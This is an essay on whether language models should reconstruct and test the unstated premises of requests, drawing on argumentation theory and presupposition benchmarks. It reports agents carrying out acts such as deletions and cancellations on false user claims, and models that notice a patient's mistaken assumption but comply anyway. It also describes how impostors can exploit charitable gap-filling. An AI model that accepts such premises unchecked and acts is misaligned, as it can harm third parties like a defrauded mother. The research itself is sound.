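# Should language models reconstruct and test the hidden premises of user requests?

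## What a request leaves unsaid

A request to a language model is reasonable only if certain things are true, and the user rarely states all of them. Suppose a man writes to an assistant that can operate his family's bank accounts: "I look after my mother's finances. Move her savings to the account below before the bank closes at five." Most such requests are probably legitimate, but a thief could send the same message, and so could an honest son who has just had a call from a fraudster posing as the bank.

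Argumentation theory, the study of how people reason with one another in ordinary language, has two tools for dealing with what a speaker leaves out. One is reconstruction, writing out the missing premises of an argument to examine them. The other is the critical question, a standard question about the points where a familiar pattern of reasoning tends to fail. The proposal is that language models should use both before they answer or act.

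The man in the example offers one thing in support of his request, that he looks after his mother's finances. That is a stated claim. It may be false, and nobody has checked it, but it is there in the message, where the assistant can weigh it or ask for proof. The transfer also depends on several things that he does not say:

- His role covers transfers, including transfers of this size (he might only pay her bills).
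- The account below is hers, or at least serves her.
- She would agree if someone asked her.
- The deadline is real, so that waiting until tomorrow would cost her something.
- No smaller step would do, such as moving part of the money or phoning her first.

Each of these is a hidden premise, which is something the user has not stated but that must be true for the request to be reasonable. People leave things out mostly because they expect the listener to know them already, so calling a premise "hidden" does not imply that the user meant to hide it.

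Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, make nearly the same distinction for agents, which are language models that act through tools, for example by sending mail or changing records. They treat an instruction as delegating an act that relies on claims the user either states or presupposes. A user who asks an agent to delete a folder and adds "It is empty" states such a claim. A user who asks it to cancel "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" presupposes that exactly one reservation fits the name.

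Agents can be less likely to act on a false premise when the user states it. In tasks like the folder one, where the record showed one item inside, 27 older agents went ahead in 67% of runs when the user had said nothing about the contents, and in 28% when the user had said that the folder was empty. The false statement gave the agents something to compare with the record. But in the reservation tasks, where a search counted two matches, adding "There is only one" raised the rate of acting from 65% to 78% among 18 older agents. The newest Claude and GPT models in the study never acted on a false claim that a record was empty.

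### Requests as arguments

A request can be read as a practical argument, whose conclusion is that somebody should do something. Here the conclusion is "the assistant should move the savings", and the premises are the stated claim plus the five items above. The man has not argued for anything, but research on conversation supports reading his request this way. Jackson and Jacobs (1980), in *Structure of conversational argument*, held that the preconditions of a speech act (a request, a promise, an assertion) determine what counts as arguing about it. For example, "That isn't her account" and "she hasn't agreed to this" are recognisable objections to the savings request, although nobody has yet made an argument for them to rebut.

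Jackson, in *Fallacies and heuristics*, calls the set of such openings a "disagreement space". It contains anything a listener could reconstruct as a belief of the speaker, and it has no definite boundary. Speakers give full arguments only when somebody objects, and they may never have thought about the grounds an objection would call for. So writing out the premises of the savings request means working out what would have to be true for the transfer to make sense, rather than guessing how the man reasoned.

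An enthymeme is an argument that leaves its conclusion or at least one premise unstated. *Enthymemes, Argumentation Schemes and Topics* (Walton and Macagno, 2009) takes an example from a logic textbook. Someone says that the corporate tax should be abolished because it encourages waste and high prices, and leaves the listener to add that anything with those effects should be abolished.

The term comes from Aristotle, though this meaning probably does not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric*, an enthymeme for Aristotle was anything that functions as a proof in public speech. One of the examples there has a practical conclusion, much as a request does: if the war caused the present troubles, the remedy is to make peace. Aristotle advised speakers to use few premises, because juries and assemblies cannot follow long chains of inference. Later readers,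 who thought that a proper syllogism has exactly two premises, concluded that an enthymeme is a syllogism with one of them suppressed. But a short argument can be complete. The encyclopedia's supplement, *The Brevity of the Enthymeme*, gives the example of a speaker who argues that the Scythians have no flute players because they have no wine, and that flute players live only where there is wine. The argument states all its premises but fails to persuade, because few listeners would accept the second one.

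One passage in Aristotle's *Prior Analytics* calls the enthymeme "incomplete", but scholars dispute whether Aristotle wrote the word or a commentator added it. Walton and Macagno lean towards the classicist Myles Burnyeat's view that Aristotle's enthymemes were arguments from generalisations that hold only for the most part, though others still read them as strict deductions. Walton and Macagno nevertheless recommend continuing to define an enthymeme as an argument with a missing premise, because that sense is so well established, and widening it to cover arguments that hold only for the most part.

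The savings request fits that wider sense well. Of its missing premises, the one that would connect "he looks after her finances" to "the assistant should move her savings" is that people who look after a relative's money usually act in that relative's interest. This generalisation has exceptions, so an assistant can accept it and still be wrong about this man.

### Presuppositions

Some hidden premises can be identified from the wording of a request. A presupposition is something the wording of a sentence takes for granted, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) lists many kinds of expression that carry one. "The prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago" presupposes that the country has a prime minister, and "China has stopped stockpiling metals" presupposes that China used to stockpile them. A clause that begins with "before" normally presupposes that the event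 it describes takes place.

The usual test for presuppositions is to negate the sentence or turn it into a question and see which assumptions remain. "Don't move her savings to the account below before the bank closes at five" still presupposes that she has savings, that there is an account below and that the bank closes at five. Neither the original request nor its negation presupposes that the account serves her interests or that she would agree. The wording also doesn't imply that missing the deadline would do any harm, though avoiding harm is the reason to meet it.

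The philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed a broader notion of presupposition, in which people, rather than sentences, presuppose whatever they expect the other party to share as background. The mother's consent might count as a presupposition in that sense. The narrower definition is more useful here because it separates premises that a model could find in the sentence itself from premises that it could find only by knowing something about banks, families and fraud.

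Presuppositions also show why "hidden premise" has to cover more than what logicians usually call a missing premise. Govier's *The Problem of Missing Premises* treats the two terms as synonyms but warns against equating either with an assumption, since an argument can depend on many assumptions that fill no gap in its reasoning. The request assumes, for example, that the mother has savings. This assumption gives no reason to move them, but the request makes no sense without it. An assistant about to act needs both missing premises and assumptions like this one to be true.

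### Four kinds of hidden premise

For the purpose of checking them, hidden premises fall into four kinds.

| Kind | In the savings request | In another request |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The bank closes at five, and waiting would cost her something | "Cancel Sophia Silva's reservation": exactly one reservation fits |
| Authority | His role covers a transfer of this size, and she would agree | "Send me the team's salary records": the user has a right to see them |
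| Purpose | The transfer serves her | "Which of these medicines are dangerous together?": the user wants to avoid the combination |
| Link from goal to means | No smaller step would do | "Delete old documents to free up space": the old documents are ones the user can spare |

The kinds of premise differ in where the evidence lies. A record or a search can often settle a fact. Authority depends on a document or another person, here the mother. Evidence about purpose is much harder to get, since a thief asked about his purpose will describe a good one. The case of the honest son with the fraudster on the phone is harder still, because his purpose is good but the transfer serves the fraudster. A model often needs no private information to test the link from goal to means, and can make some headway by considering what else would achieve the same goal.

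The example about old documents comes from *Implicit Intelligence*, for which Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) built 205 simulated tasks where a simple request carries requirements the user does not mention. They sort these requirements by what goes wrong if an agent misses them: an unmet goal, an irreversible loss, a breach of privacy, or a result that someone with a disability cannot use. Most of the requirements concern how to carry out a request. For instance, turning on "Do Not Disturb" during a medical appointment may call for an exception for emergency contacts. The hidden premises of the savings request, by contrast, mainly affect whether to carry it out at all.

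### The argument for the proposal

With these terms in place, the case for having models find and test hidden premises runs as follows.

1. A model that receives a request must supply premises that the user left out.
2. By default it supplies the premises that make the request reasonable, and does not check them.
3. A user can therefore gain by leaving a premise unsaid.
4. Reconstruction can recover the premise.
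5. Critical questions can test the premise at a cost below the harm avoided.

So models should reconstruct and test hidden premises before they comply or act.

Step 1 is the least controversial. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) expresses it as $y^* = f(E, I)$, where $y^*$ is the ideal output, $f$ is the model, $E$ is the explicit information in a request, and $I$ is the implicit information (unstated assumptions, conventions of the field and detailed requirements). The user provides only $E$, so the model has to estimate $I$ by reasoning or by asking. The best output it can produce is then $\hat{y} = f(E, \hat{I})$, where $\hat{I}$ is its estimate.

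Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's results suggest that the estimate is often poor. The best of the 16 models they tested, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in only 48.3% of the tasks. We can't infer much about ordinary requests from that figure, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one leading model had failed, and stronger models have come out since. But the result does show that the words of a request may not give a capable model everything it needs to do the job properly.

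The "must" in step 1 applies only if the model makes the transfer, because moving the money treats the mother's consent as given. If the model asks or declines instead, it doesn't have to assume anything about her consent.

Step 2 is a claim about habit, and people have a similar habit. In Jackson's account, listeners presume that what a speaker asserts or implies is true and well founded unless something counts against it. They don't search hard for counterevidence, and they look closer only when they notice a sign of a problem. Part of this habit is accommodation, in which a hearer silently accepts a presupposition so that the conversation can go on. Another part is charitable reading, in which a hearer chooses an interpretation that makes the speaker sensible, truthful or well meaning. Whether language models share the habit is an empirical question, and one study offers a sign that they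 do. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) found that models that reason before answering still left 26 to 42% of false presuppositions unchallenged.

Step 3 does not follow from step 2 alone. A user gains by leaving a premise unstated only if stating it would have made the model harder to persuade. There is some evidence of this effect in people. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) describes a study of Italian campaign slogans from 2006 in which voters mostly let contestable claims pass when the slogans only implied them, but immediately resisted the same claims when pilot versions stated them outright. For agents, the results of Zhao and colleagues are mixed. Stating a false claim about the folder made agents more careful, but stating one about the reservation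 made them less careful. A user can also gain by saying more, for instance by inventing a power of attorney, and a test aimed only at unstated premises would miss that.

The difficulty in step 4 is choosing which missing premises to write down. Current models readily produce them when asked, and *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) has a model do so in one, two or three intermediate steps. But Jackson's disagreement space has no boundary, so a model that tried to list everything the savings request depends on would never finish, and a list of harmless premises is useless if it omits the one about who owns the account. Any workable method therefore needs a rule for selecting premises.

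Step 5 compares the effort of checking a premise with the harm of acting on a false one, and both vary enormously between requests. Asking the mother a question takes a few minutes and might save everything she has, whereas the same caution over a request to rename a file would only be a nuisance. The conclusion is too strong if it means that models should test every premise of every request, and its defenders need a way to decide which premises to test. Zhao and colleagues offer one for agents. Under their rule, an agent may act if, for each claim behind the act, it has seen that the claim holds, the user has settled it when asked, or the agent discloses the doubt while the user can still undo the act. The following sections examine steps 2 to 5, beginning with the habit of charitable reading and the reasons for it.

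## Charitable reading and its limits

Speakers can leave things unsaid because listeners infer them. The philosopher Paul Grice explained how with his Cooperative Principle. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, summarises it as four expectations about a speaker: that she will say as much as the listener needs, tell the truth, stay relevant and be clear. When her words seem to fall short, the listener looks for a meaning that would satisfy these expectations. For example, when a guest says "It's cold in here", a host standing by an open window shuts it, because a mere report on the temperature would have had little point.

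Such inferences draw on shared background, which Stalnaker called the common ground, and they go wrong when the two sides start from different backgrounds. Abbaschian imagines a head of state who asks an AI assistant to write to the defence ministry but doesn't say whether the ministry should prepare an action or carry it out, because the answer seems obvious. The assistant picks the more drastic reading, and nothing in the exchange shows that it made a choice.

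### Accommodation

Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, explained how common ground can grow during a conversation. If someone says "All Fred's children are asleep" to a person who didn't know that Fred had any, the sentence presupposes that he does, and this presupposition "springs into existence" as soon as the speaker says the sentence. Lewis called this the rule of accommodation and noted that it holds only within limits and other things being equal.

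He contrasted conversation with baseball. A batter may walk to first base after four balls (pitches outside the hitting zone that he doesn't swing at). If he walks after three, he has broken the rules, and the count stays at three. But in conversation, the "score", which includes whatever the parties are taking for granted, tends to adjust so that what someone has just said becomes acceptable.

The savings request involves both sorts of score. Once the man has mentioned "her savings" and the assistant has not objected, the two of them can talk as if she has savings. But whether she has any, whose account it is and whether she would agree are more like the count in baseball, because nothing in the chat can change them. Accommodation carries little risk while the assistant is only talking, but it becomes risky when the assistant treats the accommodated assumption as evidence about the actual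 account.

Permission is a partial exception. Lewis imagines a master whose statements about what his slave may do become true because he makes them. Similarly, the owner of a file can permit an assistant to share it just by saying so. The same sentence from anyone else gives no permission, so an assistant has to know who is speaking before it accommodates a claim about authority.

Lewis added that the presuppositions arise "provided that nobody objects". A listener can stop the process by saying, in his example, "But France has three kings!" In ordinary conversation this gives people some protection, because they can speak up for themselves. In the savings request, the mother has the strongest reason to object, but she isn't in the conversation, so only the assistant can.

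It is also unclear how far accommodation can override what a listener already believes. *Lewis*, a set of MIT lecture notes on the philosophy of language, raises this question and distinguishes filling a void from rejecting a prior belief. Someone who knows that France is a republic will probably object to "the king of France". If so, listeners can accommodate most where they know least, and an assistant often has very little information about a user's family, job or rights. Sathyanathan and colleagues found that models often let false presuppositions pass even when they could have recognized them as false.

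### Three kinds of charity

Accommodation concerns single presuppositions. Charitable reading is wider, and the word "charity" covers three different favours that a listener can do a speaker.

A reader who is charitable about meaning chooses, from the things the words could mean, one that makes sense. The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that nobody could understand anybody without this kind of charity. We can't know what a speaker of an unfamiliar language means without knowing what she believes, or know what she believes without knowing what she means. Stevens explains in *Avoiding Toxic Charity in Argumentation* that Davidson's solution was to assume that she is right about the world around her. A reader who is charitable about strength supplies whatever premise would make the speaker's argument best, and one who is charitable about motive assumes that the speaker has a decent purpose.

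An office assistant that can manage staff mailboxes might receive the message "Ana has left, so please forward her email to me." "Left" could mean that she has resigned, gone on leave or just gone home. An assistant that is charitable about meaning would rule out the last, since people don't normally redirect a colleague's mail for an evening, and would probably settle on resignation. If it is also charitable about the strength of the user's reasoning, it would add the premise that he is taking over her clients, because her departure alone is no reason to send her mail to him in particular. If it is charitable about his motive, it would assume that he wants to answer those clients rather than read what she wrote about him.

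The assistant can grant any one of these and withhold the other two:

- Meaning only: it is confident that Ana has resigned, but sees no reason yet why her mail should go to this man, and has no view about what he wants it for.
- Strength only: it works out the best case for each sense of "left" (he is taking over her clients, or covering for her for two weeks) without deciding which sense he meant or whether he is honest.
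- Motive only: it believes that he means well, but doesn't know which kind of leaving he has in mind, and thinks he is wrong to suppose that the mail should come to him rather than to her manager.

An assistant that confuses interpreting a request with judging it can make two mistakes. It may take its understanding of the request as a sign that the request is fine. Or it may doubt a premise and respond as if the user had lied, when he has only misunderstood a firm's rules.

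### The dispute over charity

Argumentation theorists disagree mostly about how strong the principle of charity should be. Stevens reports that Michael Scriven defended charity partly on practical grounds, because attacking a weak version of an argument wastes effort if its author can easily repair it. Scriven also thought such attacks were unfair to the author and could lead people to abandon a good idea because somebody had phrased it badly. Ralph Johnson held that an argument deserves a charitable reading only if its author seems serious and has made some effort.

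These reasons apply fairly well to requests too. Many users write in a hurry or in a second language, and an assistant that held every clumsy sentence against them would fail many honest people.

In *The Problem of Missing Premises*, Trudy Govier objects that strong charity tends to replace the speaker's argument with one the listener would have preferred, and that it ignores that other people may think in odd or mistaken ways. She adds that if the listener only wants to know whether the conclusion is true, it is a mystery why he should pay any attention to the speaker's premises. She settles for a modest charity, which she balances against the evidence of what the speaker believes.

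With Ana's mail, this kind of distortion could do harm even if the user is honest. He may have needed only one invoice, but an assistant that had decided he was taking over her clients would give him all her future mail. Stevens calls this egocentric charity, in which the listener makes the argument strong by his own standards instead of finding out why it looks strong to the speaker. She recommends doing both, since a listener who only reconstructs the speaker's point of view may never take it seriously as a reason.

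Reading one person charitably can also put another at a disadvantage. Marcin Lewiński pointed out that a generous reading of an argument makes the objections to it look worse, and vice versa. If the assistant fills in a good reason for forwarding the mail, a complaint from Ana starts to look like a misunderstanding.

Govier thought charity was inappropriate towards people who clearly intend to deceive, and Stevens agrees. This exception is less useful to an assistant than it sounds, because competent deceivers hide their intentions.

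Fabio Paglieri and John Woods doubt that goodwill has much to do with how listeners fill gaps in arguments. Paglieri (2007), in *No More Charity, Please!*, argues that listeners fill them to save effort. Their time, attention and memory are limited, so they complete an argument with the pattern of inference that comes to mind most easily. For example, people who hear "All butterflies are short-lived, therefore the *Psittacula krameri* is short-lived" will gather that *Psittacula krameri* is a butterfly. They can't have known this beforehand, because it is a parrot, so they infer it by recognising the pattern of the argument.

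Paglieri explains trust in the same way. To believe a speaker, a listener only has to keep the thought she formed when she understood him. To disbelieve him, she has to keep track of both what he said and what she thinks is true, and if she suspects a lie, she also has to work out his intentions. Lying takes extra effort too, since the liar must invent a story and remember it. So unless either side has a special reason to do otherwise, speakers tend to be sincere and listeners tend to believe them because it is easier, not out of kindness.

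Listeners also fill the gaps in their opponents' arguments, even when doing so hurts their own side. This supports Paglieri's account, since goodwill doesn't explain that behaviour very well. But he offers parsimony as a hypothesis that still needs experimental support, and the two views may not conflict as much as his title suggests. In *Enthymematic parsimony*, Paglieri and Woods (2011) accept that some versions of charity are compatible with their view. Stevens agrees that automatic gap-filling is a matter of parsimony, but she keeps the word "charity" for cases where a listener deliberately resists a first impression that an argument is weak. Charity in this sense is advice about when to reconsider an argument, rather than a description of how people normally interpret one.

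If models fill gaps to save effort, rather than out of something like kindness, the remedy for exploitation is to have them put in more effort when a mistake would be serious, not to make them less kind. Paglieri allows for this, since he thinks suspicion can be worth the effort in a hostile environment or when a message contradicts what the listener already knows. Unlike a person, though, a language model can write out a dozen premises in seconds, and the harder part is usually finding out whether they are true.

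Speakers can also exploit parsimony. A speaker who knows that the listener will fill a gap in his argument with whatever she finds convincing can leave the gap on purpose. Paglieri's example is a question from Cicero, "Do you condemn the woman whom you accuse of nothing?", which presses the audience to agree without examining the rather weak principle behind it. A listener who completes the argument takes on part of the speaker's burden of proof, but she can hand it back by asking him to state the missing premise.

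### Attributing a premise and accepting it

A listener can attribute a missing premise to a speaker, that is, conclude that his argument or request depends on it, without accepting it as true herself. The case for reconstructing hidden premises relies on this distinction.

People often attribute a premise to a speaker without accepting it themselves. *Enthymemes* (Paglieri and Woods, 2010) proposes a procedure in which a listener first sets aside any premise she regards as notoriously false, meaning that she thinks no sane speaker of the language would believe it. She then picks the remaining candidate that gives the most familiar pattern of inference, and turns to the notoriously false ones only if no other premise works. A premise that she merely thinks false remains a candidate. The paper's example is the argument that Israel has a right to invade Gaza because groups based there have repeatedly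 attacked it. Listeners understand the speaker to assume that terrorist attacks give a right to invade the territory where the terrorists are based, even if they reject that principle themselves.

On this account, people more readily assume that a speaker is misinformed than illogical, and illogical than mad. The ranking doesn't include dishonesty and doesn't need to, because the procedure only identifies the speaker's argument, and a liar's argument can be clear.

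In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) make the same distinction for communication in general. In one example, Barbara has asked Joan to bring champagne to a dinner party. Andy objects that champagne is expensive, and Barbara answers, "Joan has money." If Andy looked only for a reading he could agree with, he would take her to mean that Joan has some money, which is true of most people. To see her point, he has to take her to mean that Joan can easily afford champagne. He must interpret the remark as if he were going to believe it, but he can then decide that Barbara is wrong.

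Some psychologists have doubted that people can hold back in this way. Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues showed people statements about the meanings of supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. People who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true, as if they had believed each statement before correcting it. But as Sperber and colleagues point out, the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran similar experiments in 2005 with statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared. People can apparently understand a statement without believing it when they have a reason to care whether it is true.

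Suppose the message about Ana's mailbox comes from an outsider who has broken into an employee's account. The premise that makes his request most reasonable is still that he is taking over her clients, which is what he needs the assistant to believe. A good impostor writes his request so that the best explanation for it is innocent. The more the assistant favors premises that strengthen the request, the more of his story it fills in for him, without his having to tell a lie it could check.

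The assistant was right to read the request charitably. By looking for whatever would make the request reasonable, it found the premise most worth checking, which it would have missed if it had dismissed the message as senseless. If it only attributes the premise to the user without accepting it, it can still look up who is taking over Ana's clients, or ask her manager. Once it forwards the mail, it has in effect accepted the premise, even if it has doubts.

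### Epistemic vigilance

Sperber and colleagues argue on evolutionary grounds that humans have mental mechanisms for epistemic vigilance, which means assessing both a claim and the person making it. They reason that a listener normally wants true and relevant information, but a speaker wants to produce some effect in the listener, and a falsehood may produce it better. If listeners couldn't adjust their trust, they could lose more from communication than they gained.

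An informant is reliable only if he is competent (he has the right information) and benevolent (he intends to share it). Even three-year-olds seem to prefer informants who have been accurate and who mean well, and four-year-olds can predict that a dishonest informant will say something false. A person making a request typically also claims enough practical or moral authority to expect the listener to comply. The man who asks for Ana's mail might be well informed and well meaning but still have no right to it.

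Listeners may also need to guard against misinterpreting the speaker, which Padilla Cruz (2016) calls "hermeneutical vigilance." An assistant exercising it would check whether the user meant that Ana had resigned, while one exercising ordinary vigilance would check whether she really had.

Philosophers have long argued that trust has to come first. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid argued that God had given people a disposition to tell the truth and a matching one to believe what others tell them. Tyler Burge has more recently argued that people are entitled to accept what others present as true unless they have stronger reasons not to. *The Problem of Missing Premises* adds Wittgenstein's point that a doubt makes sense only if other things are exempt from doubt, much as a door turns only if its hinges stay put. An assistant that demanded proof of every premise behind the savings request,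 including that the man has a mother and that banks exist, would never be able to help anyone.

This is a good argument against constant suspicion, but vigilance need not be suspicion. Sperber and colleagues call it the opposite of blind trust, not of trust. They compare it to walking down a busy street, where people trust one another not to collide but still watch where others are going, usually without noticing that they do, and pay closer attention when somebody looks drunk or aggressive. Burge's principle seems to need something similar, since a listener who never monitors what she hears is unlikely to notice a reason for doubt. The point about hinges shows that some premises must go unchecked, but it gives no reason to exempt any particular one, such as the premise that the account belongs to the mother.

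A harder problem is how well human vigilance works. Michaelian, in *The Evolution of Testimony*, distinguishes between being on the lookout for deception and actually catching it, and argues that people are much better at the former. Studies of lie detection have found only a few weak cues that someone is lying. Sperber and colleagues concede that behaviour gives liars away only rarely, but think it more important to study how people adjust their trust to the speaker, the topic and the situation. Michaelian replies that the same research suggests they don't adjust it well. On his view, people can mostly rely on what others tell them because most speakers are honest. Vigilance makes a small contribution, chiefly through deliberate checks that people seldom carry out but that work well when they do. (He leaves open whether people are better at spotting incompetence.)

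If Michaelian is right, a model would gain little from imitating people's general wariness and more from imitating their occasional deliberate checks. The average speaker's honesty probably also protects a model less than it protects people. An assistant that can move money or open mailboxes attracts people who have a reason to lie to it, and each of them can easily send the same message to thousands of assistants.

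## How often models accept false assumptions in questions

Step 2 of the argument is that a model supplies the premises that make a request reasonable and does not check them. The simplest test is a question from someone who is honest but mistaken. The model only has to answer, not take actions such as transferring money, and nobody is trying to deceive it.

Suppose someone asks why the Egyptians put the Great Sphinx of Giza east of the Nile, when in fact it stands to the west. A model that replies with a theory about the rising sun could have gone wrong in three ways:

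- It didn't know the fact, and has the Sphinx on the wrong side of the river just as the user does.
- It didn't notice the premise. Asked directly, it would have put the Sphinx on the west bank, but it never compared the question with what it knew.
- It noticed and answered anyway. Its reasoning, or even its reply, mentions the mistake and then carries on as though the user were right.

Only the last two are signs of the habit in step 2, since a model that shares the user's mistake isn't being charitable. The remedies differ too. Writing out the hidden premise should help a model that failed to notice it. But a model with the same false belief would approve the premise unless it also looked the matter up. A model that has already noticed the mistake gains little from finding it again.

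### The effect of wording

As noted earlier, Sathyanathan and colleagues found that reasoning models left 26 to 42% of false presuppositions unchallenged, averaged over five ways of asking. They put about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge to six models, wording each claim with five levels of presupposition, from a neutral question to a demand for a report. They used another model to label whether each answer agreed with the claim, and its labels were close to those of three human annotators on a sample of about 400 answers.

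With reasoning switched on, three of the models challenged these shares of the false claims:

| What the user does | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the Sphinx is east of the Nile | 79% | 79% | 84% |
| Has heard that it is, and asks to know more | 69% | 71% | 79% |
| Calls it widely accepted, and asks for evidence | 63% | 67% | 76% |
| Mentions credible sources, and asks for an article confirming it | 50% | 61% | 70% |
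| Demands a report confirming it | 30% | 63% | 59% |

Across all six models, 37 to 70% of false claims went unchallenged when the user demanded a report.

These figures are less direct evidence about step 2 than they seem, because most of the users in the table state their claim rather than rely on a hidden premise. When a user calls the location widely accepted, the model can see that claim and dispute it. In the last two rows, the user also asks the model to write in support of one side instead of answering a question, so a model that produces the report may simply be following instructions. The third row is probably a better guide to how models respond when a mistaken person just asks a question.

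Firmer wording made models more likely to agree with true claims as well as false ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro affirmed 80% of the true claims when the user asked neutrally and 91% when the user demanded a report.

Reasoning before answering raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points. In five of the six models, it helped more with false claims when the wording was strongest than when it was neutral. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained one point on neutral questions about false claims and more than 13 on demands for a report about them. This suggests that reasoning made the model less likely to accept false claims under pressure, rather than adding to its knowledge. Reasoning also made models take sides more often, and several became less accurate on claims that were only partly true. All six models date from 2025, so the absolute numbers are probably out of date.

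### Not knowing the fact

Some of these failures come from missing knowledge. With reasoning on, the six models failed to reject 15 to 21% of the false claims even when the user asked neutrally. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 16% with neutral wording and 24% when the user called the claim widely accepted. If it missed mostly the same claims both times, about two-thirds of its failures under the firmer wording would also have occurred under the neutral one.

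Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, separated ignorance from silence claim by claim. They used positions that German parties had declared before the 2024 European elections. For each position they asked a model two direct questions, one with the correct answer "yes" and one with the correct answer "no", and repeated each three times. They then asked loaded questions that took the opposite position for granted, such as whether voters had discovered that the CDU/CSU wanted to replace the euro with a German currency. (It didn't.)

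GPT-4o accepted the false position in 41% of its answers to the loaded questions and rejected it in 38%. The rest were too vague to classify. When it had answered at most one of the six direct questions correctly, it accepted the false position all three times in 85% of cases, as one would expect if it had the party's position wrong. When it had answered all six correctly, it rejected the false position all three times in only 53% of cases and failed to do so at least once in the other 47%. Lack of knowledge can't explain those failures, but the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4o missed the presupposition or detected it without correcting it.

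In 41% of the cases where GPT-4o got only two or three of the direct answers right, about what guessing would produce, it still accepted the user's version all three times. It could have said it wasn't sure, which the researchers counted as a rejection.

When a model can't look up the facts, it seems to judge a presupposition by how plausible it is. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025) tested the same three models on invented events in which a politician took part in a rival party's conference. GPT-4o did much better here and rejected 84% of the presuppositions. It accepted 18% of those about ordinary activities, such as giving a speech, but only 2% of those about unlikely ones, such as a magic show. It also accepted more when the two parties were politically close. The other two models, which were much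 smaller, accepted far more presuppositions overall (50% for Llama 3 8B and 92% for Mistral 7B).

People also rely on plausibility. As Sieker and her colleagues note, a listener who knows nothing about a speaker's pets will more easily accept that he has to take his dog to the vet than that he has to take his penguin. A model has no record of an invented speech to consult, so accepting the likelier stories may be a reasonable guess rather than a lapse of attention. But relying on plausibility offers the least protection against false assumptions that sound normal, which are probably the ones honest people hold most often.

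### Not noticing the premise

A model can also have the relevant knowledge and not use it. In *Cancer-Myth*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) first asked three cancer specialists to rate answers from models and medical social workers to 25 questions from real patients. The specialists preferred the models' answers on average, but noticed that the models often failed to correct a patient's misconception. The researchers then had models write patient questions based on 994 common myths about cancer, and kept questions where a leading model of the time had failed to correct the myth. The specialists approved 585 of them.

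In one of these questions, a 70-year-old woman has advanced lymphoma, her companions have told her that nobody will treat it at that stage, and her child asks what to expect. One model's reply went straight to palliative care, although some advanced lymphomas are curable. GPT-5 did best on the full set, fully correcting 42% of the false presuppositions. The researchers deliberately picked questions that models had got wrong, so this figure doesn't show how often models correct patients in general.

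The study is more useful as evidence of why models fail to correct false assumptions. When Zhu and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a prompt urging caution, tuned automatically on a few examples, the share of false presuppositions it corrected rose from 41% to 88%. Such a prompt adds very little information about cancer, so the model must already have had most of the facts it needed and failed either to compare them with the question or to mention them.

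In *RPCBench*, Chen, Wu and Chang (2026) removed most of the doubt about whether the model lacked the relevant knowledge by giving it the evidence. They wrote 4,623 flawed requests for recommendations of films, news, local businesses, sports goods and books, and supplied each with the user's history and the available items. For example, one user wants a book printed in type larger than 12 points, but the catalogue doesn't list type sizes, so a model that confidently names a book has made up the size.

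Nine models from 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, pointed out the flaw in 54 to 60% of requests. Two older Llama models managed only about 20%, which brings the average down to 51.5%. When a model did point out a flaw, it usually diagnosed it correctly and handled it sensibly. On scales from 0 to 1, GPT-5.5 scored 0.92 for diagnosis and 0.83 for handling. In this setting, then, models mostly fail by not pointing out the flaw at all. They did worst with requests that left out something the recommendation needed.

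Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PremiseSQL*, tested some newer models on questions about databases, which a model answers by writing an SQL query. They introduced flaws into 1,800 sound questions, such as a contradiction or a request for data the database doesn't hold, and kept the originals for comparison. When given an ordinary instruction to write a query, 16 models pointed out 32% of the flaws on average. Claude Opus 5.5 did best with 49%, and GPT-6.1-Sol pointed out 42%.

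That is a large improvement within a year over Claude Opus 4.6, which found 28%, and GPT-5.4, which found 26%. But even the best model missed half of the flawed questions.

Lin and colleagues also sorted 8,000 failures by how the model had made the flawed question answerable. Under the ordinary instruction, 81% of the failures involved an assumption that neither the question nor the database supported. For example, a model asked about the "person with id 5" may treat "person" as "actor" and write a query that runs without an error. This is the result here closest to what step 2 describes, because the model adds its own premise and gives the user no sign of it.

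However, not all of these guesses are mistakes. Many people would rather have a sensible guess than a request for clarification, but the benchmark counts the guess as a failure. Even after a warning that the question might contain errors, models caught fewer than a quarter of the ambiguous or unclear questions, but they caught more than 90% of contradictions, which are clearer errors. Both benchmarks score what a model writes, so a model that detected a flaw but didn't mention it would get the same score as one that missed it.

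### Noticing and answering anyway

Medical questions provide the best evidence that noticing a false assumption isn't always enough. In *MedRedFlag*, Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) collected 1,103 patient questions from a Reddit forum where verified clinicians reply. In each case, the clinician had redirected the question to correct a mistaken assumption. The researchers gave 100 of these questions to five models and scored whether each reply corrected any of the patient's false assumptions and, separately, whether it still provided what the patient had asked for based on those assumptions.

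In one example, which the researchers modelled on real posts, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin has stubbed her toe. It has turned red, and she asks how to remove a splinter. Someone in her position should see a doctor urgently. GPT-5 warned her that diabetic feet can become infected quickly and told her not to remove the splinter herself if the toe was red, but then gave her instructions for doing so.

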